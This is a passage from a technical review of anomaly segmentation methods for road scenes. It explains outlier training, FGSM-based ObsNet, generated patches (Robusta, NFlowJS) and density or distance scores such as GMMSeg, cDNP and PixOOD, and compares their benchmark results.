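For DINO-DETR, removing the shared classes lowered performance by about one point more than removing the others. This difference is probably real on RoadObstacle, where repeated runs varied by only about 0.1 points, but it could be chance on LostAndFound, where they varied by about 1.2 points. For Grounding DINO, removing lamps and printers lowered performance slightly more than removing the objects used in the test. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that the variety of outliers matters more than whether they match the test objects.

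Among these studies, this is the most direct test of overlap, but it doesn't fully settle the problem of the cats and dogs. The list includes dozens of animals, so close relatives of many removed animals remained in training. A stricter test would remove all animals from training and then check whether a deer is detected.

Training on a fraction of the available outliers can give most of the improvement. With no outliers, DINO-DETR had an AP of 12.0% on RoadObstacle. Adding outliers to a quarter of the images designated for them raised the AP to 46.4%, and adding them to all of those images raised it to 48.7%.

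Accurate labels matter far more. When Ilyas and colleagues kept the original boxes instead of fitting new ones to the drawn objects, AP on RoadObstacle fell from 46.9% to 1.3%. Stable Diffusion was also supposed to replace cars with other objects, but in 1,307 of 9,952 cases it drew another car. Each of these would have trained the detector to treat a car as an unknown object. Correcting them raised AP for ordinary cars from 51.0% to 54.7%.

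Leaving unlabeled outliers in the training images also hurts detection, because the detector learns to treat them as background. When Ilyas and colleagues kept objects from the 20 shared classes in the images but deleted their labels, Grounding DINO's AP on RoadAnomaly fell from 29.3% to 20.1%. Removing those objects altogether had lowered AP by less than one point.

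## Adversarial and generated training samples

A detector trained on objects from other datasets may do better on test objects that resemble them. Grcić, Bevandić and colleagues (2021), in *Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection by Robust Learning on Synthetic Negative Data*, warn that competition on public benchmarks could worsen this bias, because researchers may gradually choose outliers that suit the test images. Several methods avoid using photographs from other datasets. Some alter street images until the segmentation network fails on them, and others generate patches that look almost like part of a street.

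### Adversarial perturbations and the fast gradient sign method

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image that makes a network's prediction wrong, although a person may not notice the change. An attack keeps the network's weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss, whereas training changes the weights to lower it.

The fast gradient sign method, by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, does this in a single step:

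$$\tilde x=x+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\mathcal L(f(x),y)\big)$$

Here $f$ is the network, $y$ the correct label and $\mathcal L$ the cross-entropy loss. The gradient $\nabla_x\mathcal L$ gives how fast the loss rises as each colour value in the image increases. The sign function keeps only the sign of each component, so every colour value goes up or down by $\epsilon$.

For a small change $\delta$, the loss rises by approximately $\sum_i \delta_i\,\partial\mathcal L/\partial x_i$. If no value may change by more than $\epsilon$, each term is largest when $\delta_i$ has size $\epsilon$ and the same sign as its derivative. As long as the loss is roughly linear, this step therefore raises the loss the most within that limit, by about $\epsilon\sum_i|\partial\mathcal L/\partial x_i|$.

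Each change can be tiny because the effects of many changes add up. A region of 100 by 100 pixels has 30,000 colour values. Suppose the derivatives of the loss at one pixel with respect to these values have an average size of 0.01, and $\epsilon$ is 0.02, which is about five of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image. The loss then rises by about 6, enough to lower the probability of the correct class from 99% to 0.25%.

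### ODIN and the cost of one perturbation per pixel

Liang, Li and Srikant designed ODIN for classifiers that give a whole image one label. At test time, ODIN divides the logits by a constant, the temperature, and perturbs the image slightly to raise confidence in the predicted class, whereas an adversarial attack would lower it. It then recomputes the maximum softmax probability. Familiar images should gain more confidence from the perturbation than unfamiliar ones, which makes the two easier to separate.

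A classifier makes one prediction per image, so ODIN needs one gradient, which takes one backward pass. A segmentation network makes a prediction at every pixel, and each prediction depends on a wide area around it, so a step that raises the confidence at one pixel may lower it at another. Besnier, Bursuc and colleagues (2021), in *Triggering Failures*, point out that the method would therefore need a separate attack for each pixel. A 1920 by 1080 frame has about two million pixels, so at a tenth of a second per backward pass it would take more than two days.

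A version that needs less computation adds up the losses of all pixels and perturbs the image once. The published results on street scenes probably come from a shortcut like this. Grcić and colleagues list a higher AP for ODIN than for maximum softmax, with 22.1% versus 15.7% on RoadObstacle21 and 52.9% versus 30.1% on LostAndFound-NoKnown. FPR95 improves by only 1.3 and 3.2 points. On StreetHazards, ODIN is slightly worse than maximum softmax on both measures.

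### ObsNet: learning from failures caused by local attacks

Besnier and colleagues move the attack from test time to training. Their method, ObsNet, adds a second network, the observer, which predicts where the segmentation network's labels are wrong. Such a detector usually has too few errors to learn from, because a good segmentation network makes few mistakes on its training images. Attacks can produce as many as needed. Training works as follows:

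1. Freeze a trained segmentation network.
2. Create an observer with a similar architecture and the same starting weights.
3. Choose a region of random shape in a training image and apply the fast gradient sign method only inside it.
4. Run the segmentation network on the altered image and mark each pixel's label as right or wrong.
5. Give the observer the altered image, together with the segmentation network's output and intermediate features, and train it to predict these marks.

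If $\Omega$ is a mask with the value 1 inside the region and 0 outside, the altered image is

$$\tilde x=x+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\mathcal L(f(x),y)\big)\,\Omega$$

Let $e$ be 1 at a pixel where the label is wrong and 0 elsewhere, and let $q$ be the error probability that the observer predicts. The observer's loss is the usual one for a yes-or-no question:

$$\ell_{\text{obs}}=-e\log q-(1-e)\log(1-q)$$

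At test time there is no attack, and $q$ is the anomaly score. Any label for a lost tyre is wrong, so a perfect error detector would also find the tyre.

Besnier and colleagues give two reasons for using local attacks. First, a region with a random outline may resemble all or part of an unknown object, and would not accidentally look like something from the training set. Second, the attack moves pixels just across the boundaries between classes, into areas far from the training data where the network is often still confident. The researchers expect unknown objects to fall into the same areas.

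Training the segmentation network itself on attacked images, without an observer, lowered its mIoU from 49.6% to 41.6% on CamVid OOD and from 44.3% to 37.8% on StreetHazards. ObsNet leaves the segmentation unchanged but requires a second network about as large as the one it monitors.

### Results on three test sets

Besnier and colleagues made the CamVid OOD test set from CamVid, a small collection of street images, by pasting one animal into each of its 233 test images. The animals come from 19 species. Their version of BDD-Anomaly holds out only motorcycles and trains, and has 6,688 training images and 361 test images. The segmentation network is SegNet, an older design with dropout. The table shows FPR95 in percent.

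| Method | CamVid OOD | StreetHazards | BDD-Anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 65.4 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| Softmax with a calibrated temperature | 63.8 | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| ODIN | 60.0 | 61.3 | 60.6 |
| Ensemble of three networks | 56.2 | 51.7 | 60.3 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 50 passes | 49.3 | 45.7 | 61.1 |
| ObsNet without attacks | 54.2 | 50.1 | 62.4 |
| ObsNet with local attacks | 44.6 | 44.7 | 60.3 |

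ObsNet with attacks is best or tied for best in every comparison. The attacks add 9.6 points on pasted animals, 5.4 on simulated objects and 2.1 on real photographs. On BDD-Anomaly, the total gain over maximum softmax is only about three points.

However, these numbers measure something different from FPR95 in other papers. Besnier and colleagues evaluate how well methods detect misclassified pixels and unknown objects together, and they appear to treat correctly labelled pixels as the class to find. Their AP for maximum softmax on StreetHazards is 94.7%, while other papers report about 7% for the same score and dataset. On BDD-Anomaly, SegNet mislabels roughly 13% of pixels, while the unknown objects, motorcycles and trains, cover only a small fraction of the image. The BDD-Anomaly column therefore mostly shows how well each method detects ordinary mistakes.

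ObsNet is good at finding ordinary segmentation mistakes. On CamVid images without unknown objects, it lowers FPR95 from 61.9% to 47.7%, and it responds strongly along object outlines and on small, distant objects. This is useful for judging how far to trust the segmentation, but it is a drawback for anomaly segmentation because a badly outlined kerb and a lost tyre can get the same score.

### The attacked region and the observer's inputs

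The supplement to *Triggering Failures* compares attacks on different parts of the image. The table shows FPR95 on CamVid OOD for attacks that lower the probability of the predicted class and attacks that raise the probability of another class chosen at random. Without attacks, FPR95 is 54.2%.

| Attacked region | Lower the predicted class | Raise another class |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | 61.1% | 54.2% |
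| Whole image | 53.2% | 51.9% |
| Area of one known class | 45.6% | 46.8% |
| Square | 47.4% | 45.5% |
| Random shape | 44.6% | 44.6% |

Attacking the whole image hardly helps, while attacking any connected region lowers FPR95 by 7 to 10 points. Squares come within three points of random shapes, which Besnier and colleagues call essential. Attacking the area of a known class works as well as attacking a square, although that area has the outline of a road or a car. The benefit seems to come from disturbing part of the image and leaving the rest normal.

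They made these comparisons and found the best attack strength ($\epsilon=0.02$) on the same pasted animals as the main test, so the results on CamVid OOD may be slightly too favourable. For the other two datasets they used a much weaker attack ($\epsilon=0.001$).

The observer's inputs matter even more than the attack. In a comparison without attacks, removing the input image raised FPR95 from 54.2% to 57.0%, using a much smaller observer raised it to 60.3%, and removing the segmentation network's intermediate features raised it to 81.3%, worse than maximum softmax. These features evidently contain information about errors that the observer cannot recover from its other inputs. Post-hoc scores use only the logits, so they may miss much of this information.

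### ObsNet on SegmentMeIfYouCan

*Triggering Failures* includes no results on SegmentMeIfYouCan, but *Probing Contextual Diversity for Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection* lists ObsNet on RoadAnomaly21 with an AP of 75.4%, an FPR95 of 26.7% and a component F1 of 45.1%. Maximum softmax has an AP of 28.0% and an FPR95 of 72.1% there. This is the best evidence that ObsNet can find real unknown objects, since the benchmark uses real photographs and hidden labels. It doesn't show how much the attacks contributed, because there is no entry for ObsNet without them, and the ObsNet and maximum softmax entries may use different segmentation networks.

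Galesso and colleagues note that ObsNet lacks evaluations on other benchmarks for unknown objects. Without a result on RoadObstacle21, it is unclear how ObsNet handles small obstacles on unfamiliar road surfaces. Gravel or wet asphalt may cause ordinary segmentation errors, which ObsNet learns to flag. If its FPR95 on RoadObstacle21 were 26.7%, the same as on RoadAnomaly21, only about 1% of the flagged pixels would belong to an obstacle, compared with about 37% on RoadAnomaly21.

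### Robusta: generated images in place of attacks

*Learning to generate training datasets for robust semantic segmentation* (Hariat, Laurent and colleagues, 2023) presents Robusta, ObsNet's successor, which replaces the attacked images with generated ones. Robusta is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones, while the generator trains to make this harder. Robusta's generator turns a map of class labels into a street image.

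Hariat and colleagues create unknown objects by inserting the outline of, for example, a bear, cow or rock into the label map of a real street scene. The outlines come from MUAD, a computer-generated driving dataset. The generator has no class for bears, so in these experiments they label the outline "car", and the generator produces a bear-shaped object with a car-like texture. Robusta therefore needs the shapes of unknown objects but no photographs of them.

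Earlier generators often produced visible flaws when a label map contained something unusual. Robusta makes a coarse image with a transformer and then refines it with a second generator. Hariat and colleagues measured quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which is lower when the statistics of generated and real images are more alike. On Cityscapes label maps with foreign outlines, Robusta scored 79.5 and the earlier generator OASIS scored 90.0.

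They then trained ObsNet on the generated images and compared it with the original version. All methods in the table use DeepLabv3+ with a ResNet50 backbone. Each cell gives AP, then FPR95, in percent. Only unknown objects count as targets here.

| Method | StreetHazards | BDD-Anomaly |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 6.9 / 35.7 | 4.5 / 28.8 |
| Ensemble | 8.3 / 30.3 | 5.2 / 28.6 |
| ObsNet without attacks | 10.6 / 16.7 | 1.0 / 19.5 |
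| ObsNet with local attacks | 10.9 / 15.8 | 1.7 / 21.7 |
| ObsNet with Robusta images | 15.6 / 14.8 | 5.5 / 14.5 |
| Plain classifier with Robusta images | 13.6 / 13.1 | 2.5 / 20.1 |

The attacks make little difference in this comparison, lowering FPR95 by one point on StreetHazards and raising it by two on BDD-Anomaly. Most of ObsNet's advantage in FPR95 comes from the observer itself. ObsNet's AP on BDD-Anomaly is lower than maximum softmax's, probably because it gives its highest scores to ordinary errors instead of motorcycles and trains.

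Robusta's images help more on both datasets, though the AP on BDD-Anomaly is only one point above that of maximum softmax. Hariat and colleagues also tested the plain classifier, which separates unknown from known pixels without looking for segmentation errors, on RoadAnomaly21. The classifier had a lower AP than ObsNet with attacks (70.3% against 75.4%) and a much higher FPR95 (45.3% against 26.7%), but a slightly better component F1 (48.2% against 45.1%). They did not list results for ObsNet trained with Robusta images on RoadAnomaly21, so we don't know whether the improvement extends to that test set.

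### From GAN boundary samples to NFlowJS

Robusta's designers choose the foreign object's position and outline. An older method leaves more of the sample's design to training. Lee and colleagues trained a GAN together with a classifier for whole images. The generator was trained to produce images that pass as real and that make the classifier assign equal probabilities to all classes. A perfect picture of a known class fails the second requirement and random noise fails the first, so the generator can do reasonably well on both only with images near the edge of the training distribution.

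A GAN can satisfy these goals by generating only a few kinds of image, a failure called mode collapse. The classifier would then learn about only a small part of the edge. Grcić and colleagues therefore use a normalizing flow, a network that turns random noise into an image through reversible steps and can compute the probability density of any image. They train the flow to give a high density to all real street patches, so its loss rises if it leaves out a kind of patch, a penalty that a GAN generator lacks. The flow can also generate patches of different sizes.

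An earlier version of the method appeared in *Dense open-set recognition with synthetic outliers generated by Real NVP*, by Grcić, Bevandić and Šegvić. The later version, NFlowJS, first trains the segmentation network on normal images and the flow on small crops of street scenes. It then trains them together:

1. The flow generates a rectangular patch, with sides between 16 and 216 pixels.
2. The program pastes the patch at a random position in a street image.
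3. The segmentation network learns the usual labels on the street pixels and equal class probabilities on the patch.
4. The flow learns to give a high density to the real street patch that the generated one replaced, and to generate patches on which the segmentation network is uncertain.

With $x_c$ for the replaced patch, $p_\gamma$ for the flow's density and $U$ for equal probabilities over all classes, the flow's loss is

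$$L_{\text{flow}}=-\log p_\gamma(x_c)+\lambda\sum_{\text{patch}}\text{JS}(U,p).$$

The first term pulls the patches towards real street scenes, and the second pushes them away. The flow is not needed at test time, so the method adds very little computation.

JS stands for the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

$$\text{JS}(U,p)=\tfrac12\text{KL}(U\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\text{KL}(p\,\|\,m),\quad m=\tfrac12(U+p),\quad \text{KL}(a\,\|\,b)=\sum_c a_c\log\frac{a_c}{b_c}$$

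NFlowJS replaces the entropy-maximization loss with the Jensen-Shannon divergence because generated patches sometimes contain stretches that look like ordinary road. The segmentation network is rightly confident there, and a severe penalty would make it less confident on real roads. When the probability of one class rises from 99%, as in the earlier example, to 99.99%, the entropy-maximization loss rises from 7.10 to 11.46, while the Jensen-Shannon divergence rises only from 0.56 to 0.59. The entropy-maximization loss has no upper limit, but the divergence can never exceed $\log 2\approx0.69$, so a few misleading patches do less damage. NFlowJS also uses this divergence as its test score, after dividing the logits by a temperature of 2. A pixel gets a more anomalous score the closer its class probabilities are to equal.

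### Generated patches compared with real outliers

The table shows the benchmark results that Grcić and colleagues list. Each cell gives AP, then FPR95, in percent.

| Test set | Maximum softmax | NFlowJS |
|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly21 | 28.0 / 72.1 | 56.9 / 34.7 |
| RoadObstacle21 | 15.7 / 16.6 | 85.5 / 0.4 |
| LostAndFound-NoKnown | 30.1 / 33.2 | 89.3 / 0.7 |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 1.8 / 44.9 | 39.4 / 9.0 |
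| Fishyscapes Static | 12.9 / 39.8 | 52.1 / 15.4 |

On RoadObstacle21, NFlowJS performs as well as entropy maximization with a meta classifier, a method that trains on real outliers, and it does better on LostAndFound-NoKnown. For the first three test sets, however, Grcić and colleagues trained their network on 25,231 images from Cityscapes, Vistas and WildDash 2, while most competing networks were trained only on Cityscapes. A network trained on many kinds of road should raise fewer false alarms on gravel and wet asphalt, so part of the gain on RoadObstacle21 probably comes from the street images rather than the generated patches.

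A fairer comparison uses another group's DeepLabv3+ network, to which Grcić and colleagues added their training. It reached an AP of 43.7% and an FPR95 of 8.6% on the hidden images of Fishyscapes Lost and Found, compared with about 31% and 22% for standardized max logits on the same network. The patches thus seem to help with real obstacles, but by much less than the comparison with maximum softmax would suggest.

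Grcić and colleagues also compared generated patches with real outliers from ADE20K. They used the same kind of test as Bevandić and colleagues, with animals pasted into WildDash images and networks trained on Vistas, and averaged the results over 50 runs.

| Training | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| No outliers, maximum softmax | 5.0% | 48.8% |
| Real outliers, separate outlier head | 34.9% | 40.9% |
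| Real outliers, maximum softmax | 33.8% | 35.5% |
| Generated patches, NFlowJS | 30.2% | 32.3% |

Training with real outliers gives a slightly higher AP, while training with generated patches gives a slightly lower FPR95. The difference in AP is small compared with the variation of four to seven points between runs. NFlowJS gets most of the benefit of real outliers without using any, at least on pasted animals.

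On StreetHazards, NFlowJS even outperformed methods that use real outliers. It reached an AP of 22.2% and an FPR95 of 16.2%, compared with 19.7% and 56.2% for the outlier head and 14.6% and 17.7% for outlier exposure with maximum softmax. The plain maximum logit had 11.6% and 22.5%, with the same mIoU as NFlowJS.

*Real time dense anomaly detection by learning on synthetic negative data* (2023), which combines a flow with the training loss of DenseHybrid, reports much weaker results for NFlowJS on StreetHazards. It lists an AP of 12.1% and an FPR95 of 25.6%, which would make NFlowJS no better than the maximum logit. It also lists a lower mIoU, 60.3% instead of 65.0%. All three values are close to those that Grcić and colleagues give for the earlier version of their method, so they may describe an older or weaker model. Until someone explains the difference, the lead of NFlowJS on StreetHazards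 is uncertain.

### Artificial failures and real unknown objects

ObsNet and NFlowJS both rely on the assumption that a network reacts to artificial samples much as it reacts to a lost tyre or a deer. But an attack changes the image in whatever direction raises the loss fastest, whether or not the result looks like an object. This may leave a pattern in the network's features that no real object causes, and an observer network could learn to detect that pattern. Compared with maximum softmax, ObsNet lowered FPR95 by 25 points when Besnier and colleagues attacked square patches of the CamVid test images, and by 14 points for ordinary errors on unaltered images. Some of what ObsNet learns therefore seems specific to attacks, which would also explain why attacks helped so little with the motorcycles and trains in Robusta's comparison.

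The evidence for generated patches is stronger, because NFlowJS outperformed standardized max logits on real obstacles with the same network. Its training patches are rectangles with sharp edges, but a detector that had learned only to find such edges would not have improved on Fishyscapes Lost and Found. Grcić and colleagues also argue that, with enough data and a large enough flow, the patches will surround the training distribution, so that any unknown object lies closer to a patch than to a normal scene. They illustrate this with points on a plane, where a ring of samples can enclose a cluster. But a 64 by 64 colour patch has 12,288 values, and no practical number of samples could enclose the normal patches in that many dimensions. The network still has to generalise from the generated patches to unknown objects such as tyres, just as it would from COCO objects such as suitcases.

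## Density models of normal street scenes

Outlier exposure, adversarial training and generated patches all need stand-ins for unknown objects, whereas a density model trains only on normal street scenes. It estimates a probability density $p$ and uses $-\log p$ as the anomaly score, which is high for anything unlike the training data. The type of unknown object, such as a tyre or a deer, should not matter because the model never learns what unknown objects look like.

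A density over raw pixels would be hard to learn because a grey pixel could belong to a road, a wall or an elephant, so the model would have to evaluate it together with everything around it. Blum and colleagues considered this computationally intractable, and in 2019 they regarded generative models of whole urban scenes as an open problem. They therefore modelled the embeddings of a trained segmentation network, the feature vectors from its intermediate layers. Each vector summarises part of the image, and the vectors follow a simpler distribution than the images. The segmentation network's mIoU stays the same because the network is not changed.

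### Embedding density with a normalizing flow

NFlowJS uses a normalizing flow to generate patches, but a flow can also model features. Here the reversible network $g$ turns a feature vector $z$ into another vector $u=g(z)$ of the same length. Training shapes $g$ so that normal features end up distributed like a standard Gaussian, whose density is easy to compute. The density of the original vector then follows from the change-of-variables formula:

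$$\log p(z)=\log \mathcal N(g(z);0,I)+\log\left|\det\frac{dg}{dz}\right|$$

The first term is high when $u$ lies near the centre of the Gaussian. The second corrects for stretching by $g$. If $g$ spreads a small region over a larger one, the features must have been more densely packed in the small region than in the larger one.

For an arbitrary network, the determinant would take far too long to compute. Blum and colleagues used Real NVP, a flow built from coupling layers. Each coupling layer leaves one part of the vector, $z_1$, unchanged and uses it to rescale and shift the other part:

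$$u_1=z_1,\qquad u_2=z_2\odot e^{s(z_1)}+t(z_1)$$

Here $s$ and $t$ are ordinary neural networks, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The step is easy to reverse because $z_1$ is still available, and the log-determinant is the sum of the entries of $s(z_1)$. Many such layers, with the entries shuffled in between, can represent complicated distributions.

Suppose a vector has two entries and, when the first is 1, the layer halves the second and subtracts 1.5. The vector (1, 3) becomes (1, 0), and its log density is $-1.84-0.50-0.69=-3.03$. The vector (1, 7) becomes (1, 2) and has a log density of −5.03, so it is more suspicious. The layer may shift the second entry differently when the first is not 1, and 7 could then be normal.

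Blum and colleagues fitted such flows to the embeddings of the Cityscapes training images. They also combined several layers of the network, fitting a separate flow to each. Densities from different layers have very different scales, so they subtracted each layer's average training score and then took the minimum over the layers. A pixel therefore gets a high score only if it is improbable at every layer. The table shows AP on the Fishyscapes test sets, including two editions of Fishyscapes Web.

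| Score | Lost and Found | Static | Web, March 2019 | Web, June 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 2.9% | 15.4% | 23.6% | 23.8% |
| Void classifier | 10.3% | 45.0% | 52.9% | 56.8% |
| Nearest neighbours, one layer | 3.5% | 44.0% | 50.4% | 36.5% |
| Flow, one layer | 3.0% | 40.9% | 61.2% | 30.4% |
| Flows, minimum over layers | 4.3% | 62.1% | 78.9% | 41.9% |

Blum and colleagues conclude that flows capture the data better than nearest neighbours, a simpler density estimate that compares each embedding with the closest ones from training. This is true only of the combined flows. When each method uses only one layer, nearest neighbours have the higher AP on three of the four test sets.

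The drop between the two Web editions is more worrying. In June, the pasted objects matched the street images better in colour and blur, and the AP of the combined flows fell by almost half. The objects had also changed, but harder objects would probably have lowered the other methods' scores too. Entropy and the void classifier instead did slightly better in June. The flows were evidently responding partly to how the objects were pasted. Blum and colleagues also conclude that embedding methods are sensitive to visual appearance.

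On real obstacles, the result depends on what counts as background. The combined flows reach 4.3% AP on Fishyscapes Lost and Found but 61.7% on LostAndFound-NoKnown, which uses the same recordings and scores only the road. Many of the false alarms are therefore probably on buildings and parked cars. The model also assigns gravel about as low a probability as a lost tyre, and on the unfamiliar road surfaces of RoadObstacle21 its AP is 0.8%, compared with about 0.3% for random scores.

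### FlowEneDet: two numbers per pixel and two kinds of pixel

Gudovskiy, Okuno and Nakata (2023), in *Concurrent Misclassification and Out-of-Distribution Detection for Semantic Segmentation via Energy-Based Normalizing Flow*, shrink the flow's input from a long feature vector to two numbers. One is the negative of the energy score, and the other is a counterpart meant to represent misclassified and unknown pixels. (They print the counterpart as $\log(1-e^{-s_{\text{E}}})$, which is undefined for negative energies such as the −12.01 of the clear road pixel, so their software presumably computes it differently.)

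Their method, FlowEneDet, also trains on more than normal pixels. It divides the Cityscapes training pixels into positives, which the segmentation network labels correctly, and negatives, which are misclassified or void. The flow estimates how well a pixel fits each group, and Bayes' rule turns the two densities into the probability that the pixel is a negative, which is used as the anomaly score. Shoeb and colleagues list FlowEneDet as a method without outlier exposure, although the void pixels serve as proxy outliers. Like ObsNet, it is designed to flag ordinary segmentation mistakes as well.

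The flow uses windows of 7 by 7 positions, so neighbouring pixels influence the score. In one version, it also receives a 32-number summary of the network's features. On the validation images of Fishyscapes Lost and Found, with the transformer network SegFormer-B2, the version without this summary reached an AP of 39.9% and an FPR95 of 18.7%. Adding the summary changed these to about 42% and 11.1%. Averaging the scores from three image sizes then brought them to 56.1% and 3.9%. This averaging gave the largest gain in AP and would also work with other scores. Using smaller windows or a simpler covariance matrix lowered AP by about four points, roughly the variation between training runs.

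On the older DeepLabv3+ with a ResNet101 backbone, the energy score had an AP of 25.8% and an FPR95 of 32.3%. FlowEneDet improved these to 37.1% and 11.4%. Standardized max logits came close, at 36.6% and 14.5%. With the feature summary, FlowEneDet's AP on this network fell to 28.7%. On the hidden test images, FlowEneDet had an AP of 50.2% and an FPR95 of 5.2%, but there it used SegFormer and the three image sizes.

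### GMMSeg: a mixture of Gaussians for each class

A much simpler density model fits one Gaussian to each class's features. The score is the Mahalanobis distance to the closest class, which weights a deviation more heavily in directions where the class varies little. Gudovskiy and colleagues list an AP of 20.9% for it on RoadObstacle21, compared with 15.7% for maximum softmax on the same type of network.

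A single Gaussian fits a class poorly if its members look very different, as asphalt and cobblestones do. In *GMMSeg* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), each class $c$ has a weighted mixture of $M$ Gaussians, and the mixtures replace the softmax layer of the segmentation network:

$$p(z\mid c)=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\pi_{cm}\,\mathcal N(z;\mu_{cm},\Sigma_{cm}),\qquad p(c\mid z)=\frac{p(z\mid c)}{\sum_{c'}p(z\mid c')}$$

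Suppose an ordinary road pixel has a density of $10^{-3}$ under the road class, while a pixel on a strange object has $10^{-9}$ under road and $10^{-12}$ under each of the other 18 classes. The second formula still gives the strange pixel a 98% probability of being road because, like softmax, it only compares the classes with one another. But the strange pixel's density under road is a million times lower than the ordinary pixel's. GMMSeg can therefore treat a pixel as unknown if its density is low under every class.

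Liang and colleagues fit the mixtures with expectation-maximization (EM), which alternates between estimating how strongly each Gaussian accounts for each training feature and refitting the Gaussians accordingly. The cross-entropy loss trains only the feature extractor. If it also trained the mixtures, they would learn to separate the classes and might no longer describe where the features lie.

GMMSeg requires retraining the whole network, but this raised mIoU on Cityscapes by 0.5 to 0.8 points. Gudovskiy and colleagues list an AP of 55.6% and an FPR95 of 6.6% for it on the hidden images of Fishyscapes Lost and Found. With the same type of network, standardized max logits reached an AP of 31.1% and an FPR95 of 21.5%. PEBAL and DenseHybrid have a lower AP than GMMSeg, at about 44% each, although they train on borrowed outliers. The result suggests that a density model works better when the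 features are trained together with it. The embedding flow had to use features trained only to separate 19 classes, which may discard the information needed to distinguish a tyre from the road.

### cDNP: distances to stored features

Nearest-neighbour methods don't fit a distribution. They store features from the training images and measure how far a new feature is from them, since a large distance means that few normal features lie nearby. Galesso, Argus and Brox (2022), in *Far Away in the Deep Space*, keep 100,000 reference features. Their score is the average Euclidean distance to the three closest ones:

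$$s_{\text{N}}(z)=\frac13\sum_{r\in N_3(z)}\lVert z-r\rVert$$

Here $N_3(z)$ contains the three nearest reference features. The combined method, cDNP, rescales this distance and the energy score to a common range and adds them.

The nearest-neighbour score in Fishyscapes had done poorly on real obstacles, and the researchers trace such failures to the choice of features. They compared four encoders, two convolutional (ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-T) and two attention-based (MiT-B2 and ViT-S). Each cell gives AP, then FPR95, in percent. The energy and distance scores always use the same trained network.

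| Encoder | RoadAnomaly, energy | RoadAnomaly, distance | StreetHazards, energy | StreetHazards, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 28.6 / 63.0 | 27.8 / 54.7 | 23.9 / 19.3 | 15.3 / 25.9 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 40.0 / 59.4 | 40.9 / 40.0 | 15.8 / 25.2 | 20.3 / 18.7 |
| MiT-B2 | 69.6 / 27.7 | 72.6 / 18.4 | 16.1 / 25.3 | 37.3 / 20.4 |
| ViT-S | 56.4 / 34.5 | 79.5 / 19.8 | 18.2 / 28.9 | 45.7 / 18.4 |

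With ResNet50, storing 100,000 features does not improve AP on RoadAnomaly and clearly lowers it on StreetHazards. With ViT-S, it raises AP by 23 points on RoadAnomaly and 28 on StreetHazards. Nothing else differs between the two scores, so the features evidently contain information that the logits lack, as they did for ObsNet.

Adding the energy score helps the convolutional encoders most. Galesso and colleagues write that the combination always beats both of its parts, but their table has exceptions. On StreetHazards with ViT-S, for example, AP falls from 45.7% to 43.9%.

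They attribute much of the advantage of transformers to the attention mechanism, which splits each feature vector among several heads. Distances become less informative as the number of dimensions grows, and the split seems to counteract this. Applying the same idea to convolutional networks improved them too. They observed that detection tends to peak before segmentation training ends and then decline, so the network with the best mIoU may not be the best at finding unknown objects.

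### PixOOD: prototypes and calibrated scores

PixOOD replaces the stored features with learned prototypes and keeps the classes separate. It uses DINOv2 without changing its weights. de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, describe the method, which works on small image patches:

1. A small network trained on Cityscapes gives each patch a logit for each of the 19 classes.
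2. For each class, a clustering algorithm condenses the training features into 1,000 prototypes.
3. A new patch gets two numbers per class, namely its logit and its distance to the nearest prototype of that class.
4. A two-dimensional Gaussian describes how these pairs are distributed for normal patches of the class. PixOOD compares its density with a reference density for unknown objects, which does not come from outlier images.
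5. A lookup table converts the result into $F_c$, the share of the class's training patches that fit the class no better than the new patch does.

The score is $1-\max_c F_c$. If a patch fits road better than only 2% of the road training patches do, and ranks even lower in every other class, its score is 0.98. This score is easier to interpret than a log density. Classes with naturally scattered features also get no more false alarms than compact ones, at least on images like those in training.

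Shoeb and colleagues list PixOOD with an AP of 88.9% and an FPR95 of 0.3% on RoadObstacle21. On LostAndFound-NoKnown, its AP of 85.1% is the highest in their table, and it uses no outlier data. Their own maximum-logit test with a DINOv2 backbone reached an AP of 42.7% on RoadObstacle21 and 60.2% on LostAndFound-NoKnown. The networks differed, but the gaps are large enough to suggest that the backbone alone does not explain them.

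All of these results cover only the road. With a smaller DINOv2 backbone, de Martino and colleagues measured an AP of 87.5% on the road region of LostAndFound. On the full frame, AP was only 0.2% and FPR95 was 70.5%. The full-frame test treats everything except the marked obstacles as normal, including any unknown bins beside the road. Such objects could explain some false alarms, but hardly false alarms on 70% of the normal pixels. Buildings, trees and sky are all Cityscapes classes, so a good model of normal scenes should accept most of them.

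### Why improbable and unknown are different things

Even a perfect density model would make mistakes. Shoeb and colleagues point out that a density score cannot separate unknown objects from outliers within the training distribution, such as an unusual truck or a road under strange light. These outliers also have a low density, even though they belong to known classes.

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), by Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, demonstrates the opposite error. Generative models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers, which were not in the training data. The house-number photographs are smoother, which makes their pixels easier to predict from neighbouring ones. A model of street pixels might similarly assign a higher likelihood to a plain cardboard box than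 to a leafy tree. The experiments used whole images, and features depend less on such low-level regularities, but the results show that a high likelihood does not guarantee familiar content.

The geometry of many dimensions contributes to the problem. For a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions, the log density at a point $x$ is

$$\log p(x)=-500\log(2\pi)-\tfrac12\lVert x\rVert^2$$

At the centre, the last term is zero. For a typical sample, $\lVert x\rVert^2$ is the sum of 1,000 squared values that average 1, so it is close to 1,000. The log density is therefore about 500 nats (units of the natural logarithm) higher at the centre, which makes the density about $e^{500}$ times higher. Yet almost every sample lies at a distance of about 32 from the centre. An input at the centre would get the lowest anomaly score, although it resembles no training example. A typicality test, which flags unusually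 high densities as well as low ones, would catch this input but would still flag the rare truck.

Density also depends on how the features are expressed. Replacing a feature with its logarithm loses no information, but it stretches some parts of the scale and squeezes others, so different inputs may then have the lowest density.

### Likelihood ratios

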